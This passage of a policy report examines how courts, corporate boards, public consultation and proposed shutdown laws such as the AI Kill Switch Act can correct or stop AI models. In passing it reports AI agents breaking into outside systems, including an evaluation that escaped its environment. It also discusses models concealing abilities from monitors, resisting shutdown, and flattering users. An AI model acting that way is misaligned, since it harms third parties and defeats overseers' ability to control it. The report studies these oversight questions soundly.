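An injunction would probably affect OpenAI's testing and training more than the models customers already use, because Bonta's main complaints are about weak isolation and monitoring. OpenAI has planned tighter network controls, monitoring of its models' reasoning, and a more centralised response to incidents. A court order could make such plans binding, so that a judge could punish OpenAI for abandoning them. It might also affect later products if OpenAI had to delay a release or train its models differently to pass stricter tests.

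OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a reasonable argument for rules covering all developers, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's own decisions. He also said the company had published detailed reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this, complaining that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit followed a two-month investigation. That is quick by the standards of public bodies, but any order could still be years away.

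Four days earlier, several nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites one case in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and another in which agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the groups want to stop the companies from developing advanced systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they have lost money or property, because they are private plaintiffs.

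Developers can also argue that courts shouldn't make such decisions. In an earlier case about the risks of AI, OpenAI called regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Scientific American, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That argument has some force against a request to halt a whole field of research, but much less against an ordinary claim that a company misled its customers or sold a dangerous product.

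### Selling the power to correct a model

A developer's owners can also sell its models, along with the power to correct them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November a Delaware court approved the rules for an auction, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The winner, a company called Smirks and Pangs, is due to get the brand, website, apps and AI models for more than $32m in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The deal also covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

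*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture fund called Octave Fund I formed Smirks and Pangs in November, so the company was only a few weeks old. If the court approves the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, the new owner will decide whether to retrain the models, loosen their filters or let teenagers back into open-ended chat. Character.AI's chief executive said the buyer was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. That is reassuring, but families could not rely on this statement as they could on a court order.

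Disney will separately pay $20m for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Disney and the platform's owner could therefore both use the same technology, and an order to one would not automatically bind the other.

Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for protecting users' data. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the 48-page contract contained none of them, but the judge could still add them to the order approving the sale. The states have some basis for this in bankruptcy law. If a company's privacy policy restricts the transfer of personal data, either the sale must follow that policy or the judge must review the transfer, usually with advice from a privacy ombudsman.

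No equivalent review covers the safety of a model. The states could still object to the sale unless the buyer agreed to keep the limits on minors, accept outside testing, or preserve old versions as evidence. A buyer in a hurry might agree. In 2025 the nonprofit that bought the genetic testing company 23andMe out of bankruptcy promised extra privacy protections after many states objected to the sale. But a bankruptcy judge also has to consider the creditors, and every condition may lower the price. Character.AI's two winning bids bring in at most about $45m in cash, less than its debts.

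Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits by people such as Garcia, but state officials can continue to enforce safety laws. A buyer usually takes a bankrupt company's assets free of most old claims. The buyer would still be liable for harm it causes itself, but if it is a newly formed company, it may have little money to pay damages.

### How well litigation corrects a model

Litigation can expose faults. The public learned of OpenAI's 80 incidents through Bonta's investigation, and plaintiffs can demand internal records that no journalist could obtain. Courts can also move quickly to protect evidence. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. But somebody has to suspect a fault before suing, and the refused loan applicant may never suspect one.

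Reaching a decision is slower. Garcia's case lasted more than 14 months and ended without a verdict. A settlement can be the right choice for a grieving family, but it may leave the next family without a ruling to rely on or a public record of what the company knew. The developer might also pay a plaintiff more to avoid an injunction than the injunction would be worth to that plaintiff. A state's lawyers have more reason to insist on changes that protect everyone, though they too may settle for money.

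If a judge orders a change, the developer's engineers have to make it. American courts require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do, so an order to "make the model safe" would be too vague. Compliance is easier to check when an order names specific features, as the Raines requested, but those features may become outdated within a year. Regular outside testing would adapt better to new models, provided the tester had enough access and the judge was willing to supervise the company for years.

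Orders can last much longer than model versions. FTC orders usually run for 20 years, although a later commission can cancel them. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, a year after finalising it. Changes a developer makes voluntarily during a lawsuit are even less secure, because the developer can reverse them after the case ends unless the settlement forbids it.

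## Public influence inside the developer

A board or committee inside a developer could stop a model sooner than any court, without a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. Both companies have also asked members of the public how their models should behave.

| Who has a say | Who chooses them | What they can stop | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
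| Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Its existing directors | It can replace the company's directors | Dismissed the chief executive in 2023, who returned within five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | A release, on safety or security grounds | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | It can replace most directors, and must approve one narrow kind of deployment | None public |
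| People the companies consult | The companies | Nothing | None |

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a business that the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 that board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a governance expert who testified for Elon Musk in a later lawsuit against OpenAI, considered dismissal appropriate whenever a nonprofit's board decides that its chief executive is not advancing the mission.

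Within days of Altman's removal, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and had offered to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

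The board could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff work for his successor. It also never explained its reasons in any detail, so employees may have been defending their leader as much as their shares. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. The episode is good evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board that tries to replace the managers. It is weaker evidence about a board that only wants to stop a model, because employees have much less reason to resign over a release that is a few weeks late.

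### What two attorneys general obtained

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and spent about a year reviewing the plan.

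Under the October 2025 deal, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.

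The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that the committee gained the authority to delay launches in September 2024, when Altman left it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI confirms that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the foundation and the company is also supposed to give the committee an effective right to approve safety and security decisions.

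When the company's own directors decide such questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must therefore ignore the profit from leaving a fault in place, which is B in the earlier model of a developer's incentives. But the memorandum mentions halting a release, not withdrawing a model that people already use. The committee could argue that withdrawal is a safety measure too. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue, so it is unclear whether the committee could act on a model that flatters its users, let alone one that wrongly refuses loans.

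The company also has to publish the OpenAI Charter as a description of how it will carry out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Outsiders cannot trigger this promise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to explain how it would keep the promise.

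### Who can enforce the agreement

*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) notes that Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In practice, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can mostly watch and ask questions. California's attorney general is entitled to quarterly meetings with senior managers, advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control. A San Francisco court would settle disputes.

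Neither attorney general gained the power to order a change to a model. The California agreement applies only to its two parties, so a person harmed by ChatGPT would probably have no claim under it. California later sued OpenAI under competition and nuisance law rather than under the agreement.

### Whether the committee has stopped anything

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring was announced, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain quotes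 this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour. Kolter did not say what faults the committee had found, and the length of the delays is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the requests burdened the company.

OpenAI's managers appear to have made the company's best-known recent decisions to pause or delay a model. Its August 2026 pause in training was its first for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). In September the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes that delay to researchers' worries and describes no role for the committee. The committee may have been involved in private. If it was not, these cases show that managers will sometimes pause or delay a model themselves, but not what happens when they don't want to.

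The Hugging Face break-in is a less encouraging case. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the early warning signs. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation, but the committee can use its power to stop a model only if it hears about the problem in time.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

The foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors would be a stronger threat if the two boards had different members. Former employee Page Hedley pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the boards were identical at the restructuring except for Kolter. The agreement required that, within a year, one more director serve only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation says it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, in September 2026, and that he also joined the committee and attends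 the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two independent directors among the 11 on the foundation's board. A majority is six votes, so to dismiss a company director, those two, Kolter and Christiano, would have to persuade at least four of the nine people who sit on both boards, one of whom might be the director facing dismissal.

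The overlap also gives the foundation a financial conflict. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. If withdrawing a popular model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose nearly $20 billion that it could have spent on medical research. The mission-only rule forbids the company's directors from considering shareholders' money in a safety decision, but it is hard to prove what a director considered.

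The committee also seems understaffed. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If so, the committee depends on the company for most of what it knows. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026 it began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could give the committee a second source of evidence.

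Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the agreement, called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Christiano may turn out to be a demanding overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thinks outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far given them little evidence of this kind.

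The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the past conduct of OpenAI's leaders, so it doesn't settle whether the committee works.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a similar role to people outside the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five places for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trustees elect their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, at first one out of five and eventually a majority (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The shares also entitle them to advance notice of certain major board decisions.

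In early October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board but did not hold a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had filled three of its seats and left one vacant. Shareholders had filled the other three, two of them with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the two groups disagreed, the chief executive would break the three-to-three tie. The trust could prevent this by filling its vacant seat.

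According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the directors after the company sells shares to the public, but it will have no vote on other matters that go to shareholders. A single share owned by the seven founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on those matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check all its conditions.

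These arrangements protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to spend less on safety, but they do much less to protect the public from Anthropic's managers, because the founders include the chief executive and the president. Employees could decide the outcome of a serious dispute, as at OpenAI in 2023, though at Anthropic they would have a formal vote.

The trust also has few ways to stop a particular model. Its approval is required for deployments justified mainly by the risks rivals already pose. To stop any other deployment, it would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to instruct the chief executive. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that two of the trust's appointees, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. This may give the trust a quicker way to raise concerns. There is no public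 record of the trust removing a director or blocking a model, and Amodei himself announced the November pause in new releases.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit, and that duty includes no special rule for safety decisions. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls this kind of latitude "wiggle room". OpenAI's committee has the more useful power for correcting a model, because it can act on one release without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company they oversee, but the public chooses neither the trustees nor the committee's members.

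### Asking the public how a model should behave

Developers have also consulted the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, meaning a list of principles for training a model. In this training, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then judges which of two answers follows them better. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

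The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across different groups of voters, and reworded them as training principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's principles had more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

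The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well at language and maths, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. This result depended on both the public's principles and the researchers' choices in selecting and rewording statements.

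Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights.

In 2025, OpenAI ran a project it called collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to difficult requests, and checked their preferences against the Model Spec, its published guidelines for its models. The participants mostly agreed with the guidelines. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes, adopted some and rejected or postponed others. More recently, Anthropic has invited people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to show how it addresses them.

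None of these participants could compel a change. They could not choose the questions, appeal when the company rejected a proposal, or stop the company from reversing a change later. Consultation is still worth doing, because a well-chosen sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points. Complaints from the users who post most on social media, which got GPT-4o restored, are a much less accurate measure.

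But surveys are poorly suited to finding faults that affect few people. If a lender's model had wrongly refused one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, and that person would have to know about the error to report it. Developers can use public input to learn which general principles people want, but to correct a particular fault they need evidence from the people it harmed.

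### Models built by public institutions

A public institution could avoid the conflict with investors by building the model itself. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights of two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data.

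The researchers and their institutions decide whether to train a new version of Apertus. Swiss voters influence this only distantly, through the parliament that funds the institutions. Outsiders have more freedom than with most open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can adjust the finished weights or retrain the model from the beginning and change what it learns. But nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

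The developers planned for one kind of correction after release, the removal of personal data. They can add people's removal requests to a filter for the model's answers, and they advise anyone running Apertus to download the latest filter every six months. The filter can correct copies the developers don't control, but the licence does not oblige anyone to use it. A company that runs Apertus for customers can enforce such a filter on its own service or shut the service down. Swisscom is one such company, and the Swiss state owns a majority of it, so the government has some influence over that copy as a shareholder.

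Apertus was cheap by commercial standards. Training the larger version took about six million graphics-processor hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $12 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments or the supercomputer's other costs. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz. That sum covers many models and years of serving customers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but no public project has resources on that scale.

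On general-knowledge tests, the larger Apertus model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, released in July 2024, but it was weaker at maths and programming than the best open models of its time. It is far behind the commercial models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Apertus may be good enough for translating documents or summarising records, and a public body that uses it for such work can correct its own copy without asking a company. Most people will probably keep using more capable commercial models, and a public alternative gives them no say over those models.

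## Designing a legal power to correct models

A legislature that wanted to give the public a say over commercial models could require developers to keep a working method of correcting those models, to use it when ordered, or both. A working method achieves little if the developer doesn't want to use it and nobody can order it to, and an order may fail if nobody has tested the method.

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill containing both duties, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The table divides a mandate into nine parts and shows how the bill treats each.

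| Part of a mandate | The bill's answer |
|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Evidence | No stated standard |
| Possible orders | Proportionate action, from suspending one account to shutting down the model |
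| Keeping the lever working | Rules within 90 days, renewed every year; no compulsory drills |
| Verification | An audit, operating records, an inspection or another forensic review |
| Appeal | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and court review on request within 60 days |
| Restoring access | No provision |
| Hospitals, utilities and other dependants | Notice where practicable; CISA must consider backups when writing its rules |

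### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100m at current American cloud prices. The company must also offer the model to others through an API or hosted service and have earned at least $500m from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that operate someone else's model can also be covered, so an order could apply to a large cloud host that still runs a faulty version after the developer has replaced it.

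The revenue test may leave out the newest models. If it applies to each version separately, a model released in June will have earned nothing the year before. The problem disappears if the test covers all of a developer's large models together. CISA could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

The $100m test also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computing power before the bill applies. The hypothetical lender's model would probably meet neither test, although it could harm thousands of applicants.

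### Incidents and the exception for testing

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that one of these has occurred:

- something has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model has done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100m in economic damage;
- the model has concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
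- people have lost control of the model, which includes the model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Each must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults. The exception is sensible because testers often try to make a model hide its abilities or resist shutdown. If every successful attempt counted as an emergency, developers would have a reason to test less.

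But the exception could exempt the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted much of the support for the bill. OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The break-in might also fall outside the bill because the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

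The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment before they attacked another company. That is a good argument, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute it because the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment, and by covering models that a developer uses internally.

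In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say the bill deals with both the OpenAI incident and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order either, because a credible warning would not be enough for an order. Officials had learned of a way past one model's safeguards, but there is no public evidence that any of the four incidents had occurred.

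In another respect, the trigger is too broad. A model that flatters users because training rewarded their approval is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Officials would have to decide what a model was "pursuing", which even its developer may not know.

### From the order to the appeal

When CISA writes the rules, it must consider requiring developers to prepare graduated measures. These include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill therefore includes rollback among these measures, but not in its list of actions for emergency orders. The Secretary could perhaps order a rollback anyway, because that list is not exhaustive. But a developer would have no duty to keep an older version ready unless CISA's rules required it.

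The bill does not mention retraining. This seems right for an emergency power, because officials can define precisely what stopping a model means but would struggle to specify how to repair one.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A withdrawal as short as Anthropic's in June could therefore end before any judge ruled on it. Customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have no right to petition under the bill.

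Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20m a day, and other violations up to $2m. A company that earns $50bn a year takes in about $137m a day. If it considered only revenue and the fine, it would gain by defying an order that would cut its revenue by more than about 15%. But the attorney general could also sue, and a company that ignored a judge would risk contempt of court.

The bill's most serious omission is that it sets no end date for an order. It also does not require officials to review the order, and it sets no test that a repaired model could pass to return to use. A temporary shutdown could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. Congress could make each order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence.

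In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### Five other designs

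| Proposal | What sets it off | Strongest measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The start of training | A duty to be able to shut the model down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Anthropic's framework | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Limits on a model already in use | Published in June 2026 |
| Toner's regular checks | The calendar | None specified | Suggested in June 2026 |
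| UK amendment | A catastrophic risk from a compromise involving AI | Shutdown of an AI system or data centre | Proposed in 2026 |
| White House accord | Signature by the company | The company's own repairs | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

SB 1047 would have barred developers from starting to train a model until they had a way to shut it down. The bill covered models costing more than $100m to train, and its definition of a full shutdown included stopping training, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It would therefore have applied earlier in a model's life than the AI Kill Switch Act. But requiring OpenAI to have a way to shut a model down would not have made its staff use it before the Hugging Face break-in.

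Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" by regulating large models but not smaller, specialised ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting. The lender's model illustrates his point, which applies equally to the AI Kill Switch Act.

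Anthropic (2026) proposes that the government act on evidence about a model instead of waiting for an incident. Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted results and publish a review. A government agency could act if the evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

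According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's proposal gives evaluation more legal force than OpenAI's, under which the evaluator cannot block a release. Anthropic's proposal also covers smaller models than the AI Kill Switch Act does, with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in training. That much training would cost about $14m if each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rented for $2 an hour.

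Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that a release is the best time for a check. She told Axios that testers would be under pressure to rush because companies want to launch quickly. She would instead assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. This would cover models a company never releases, such as the one behind most of the trouble in OpenAI's July test. But a quarterly assessment could easily miss an incident that develops in two weeks, and an assessor who found a problem would still need someone with the power to act on it.

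In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would give the government last-resort powers. A minister could order a shutdown if there were reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a compromise of important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Unlike the American bill, the amendment would allow action before the worst harm occurred. It would also require drills, incident reports and measures to prevent a recurrence before a data centre reopens. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

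The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) relies on the companies that signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it.

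In December the companies agreed to form internal teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could find a serious fault and still have no power to make the company correct it.

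### Political misuse

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike or to help its rivals. This risk is realistic because a federal judge has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Just Security describes a wider suspicion that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons.

Anthropic's framework has the best safeguards against misuse of this power. It suggests limiting the agency to the listed violations, requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, and making it sue instead of imposing remedies itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act provisionally, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The AI Kill Switch Act also lists its triggers and requires a report to Congress, but its vague definition of lost control would give a hostile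 official wide discretion.

The British minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The amendment also expressly lets the High Court cancel enforcement measures or award compensation for them, but it does not expressly extend these powers to the original shutdown order. SB 1047's shutdown duty and Toner's checks are less open to misuse because neither by itself lets an official stop a model.

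Officials can misuse power over models even without a mandate. In June the government used export law to withdraw two models, without published evidence or a prompt hearing. Similar pressure is possible under the accord, because a company might agree to an informal request that no court would review. A narrow law with a quick appeal would probably restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

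### Weak evidence

Serious incidents are rare, so even careful officials may act on many false alarms. Suppose they receive 20 warnings a year, of which two are genuine. If they recognise 90% of the genuine ones and wrongly believe 10% of the others, they will issue an average of 1.8 justified orders and 1.8 mistaken ones a year. Demanding more proof would reduce the mistakes but delay the justified orders.

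Officials can limit the harm from a mistaken intervention by requiring stronger evidence for more drastic action. A credible warning might justify disabling one ability for three days, while a full shutdown would need much stronger proof. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated measures suit this approach, but the Act requires that an incident has already happened, which rules out acting on a warning alone. The British amendment's "reasonable grounds" standard is better suited to early action, but the shutdown it provides for is a drastic first step.

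Regular evaluation also gives officials evidence before an emergency. Toner's checks would provide it, and the accord's audits might too if the government saw the results. SB 1047's shutdown duty doesn't depend on such evidence because it applies whether or not anyone has found a fault. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign some of them at random.

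### Attackers and dependent services

A shutdown system could attract attackers, because a forged order might cut off millions of people from a model. But developers can already withdraw their models, so a mandate need not create a new way to shut them down. The government could send an order that the company's staff confirm through a second channel, so it would not need direct access to the company's computers. The British amendment requires secure channels and regular exercises. The AI Kill Switch Act requires neither, though CISA could add them.

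Some designs add switches. An early draft of SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computer clusters to be able to cut off a customer's training run, according to the California State Assembly. Such a switch provides a backup if the developer fails to act, but gives attackers another target. Anthropic's and Toner's designs and the accord add no switch, but attackers could still target evaluators with access to powerful models. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to protect that access as carefully as a developer should.

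A model might also resist being stopped. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports concern that future models could get around a kill switch. Drills can reveal that a control is broken, but they cannot prove that it would work against a model trying to defeat it. This is a reason to keep some controls, such as the power supply, outside the model's reach.

A genuine order can also do harm. Closing a data centre, as the British amendment allows, would stop unrelated customers' work. If a hospital learns of a shutdown only when it happens, it has no time to arrange a replacement. Hospitals and utilities could register with the developer in advance and practise working with an older model or with staff alone. An order could then give them a few extra hours or days, unless the fault itself endangered patients. Anthropic's framework limits disruption by reserving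 restrictions on deployed models for extreme cases. Toner's checks, SB 1047's duty and the accord would cause little disruption by themselves, but they would do less to stop a dangerous model.

### Large and small developers

Rules can favour large companies because many of the costs of compliance are fixed. A cost of $10m a year would be 2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500m, but only 0.02% for one with $50bn. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance.

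The accusation is not very convincing against this proposal, which exempts any developer that earns $500m or less from AI and spends no more than $1bn a year on AI research. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts small companies too. SB 1047 had no revenue test, but its threshold was $100m in training costs, which few small companies could have afforded. Toner did not specify what size of developer her checks would apply to, so they would need a similar exemption.

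An exemption for small companies also exempts any dangerous model that one of them builds. Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The British amendment avoids this problem because it applies to data centres, regardless of who developed the model, so it could even reach some copies of open-weight models.

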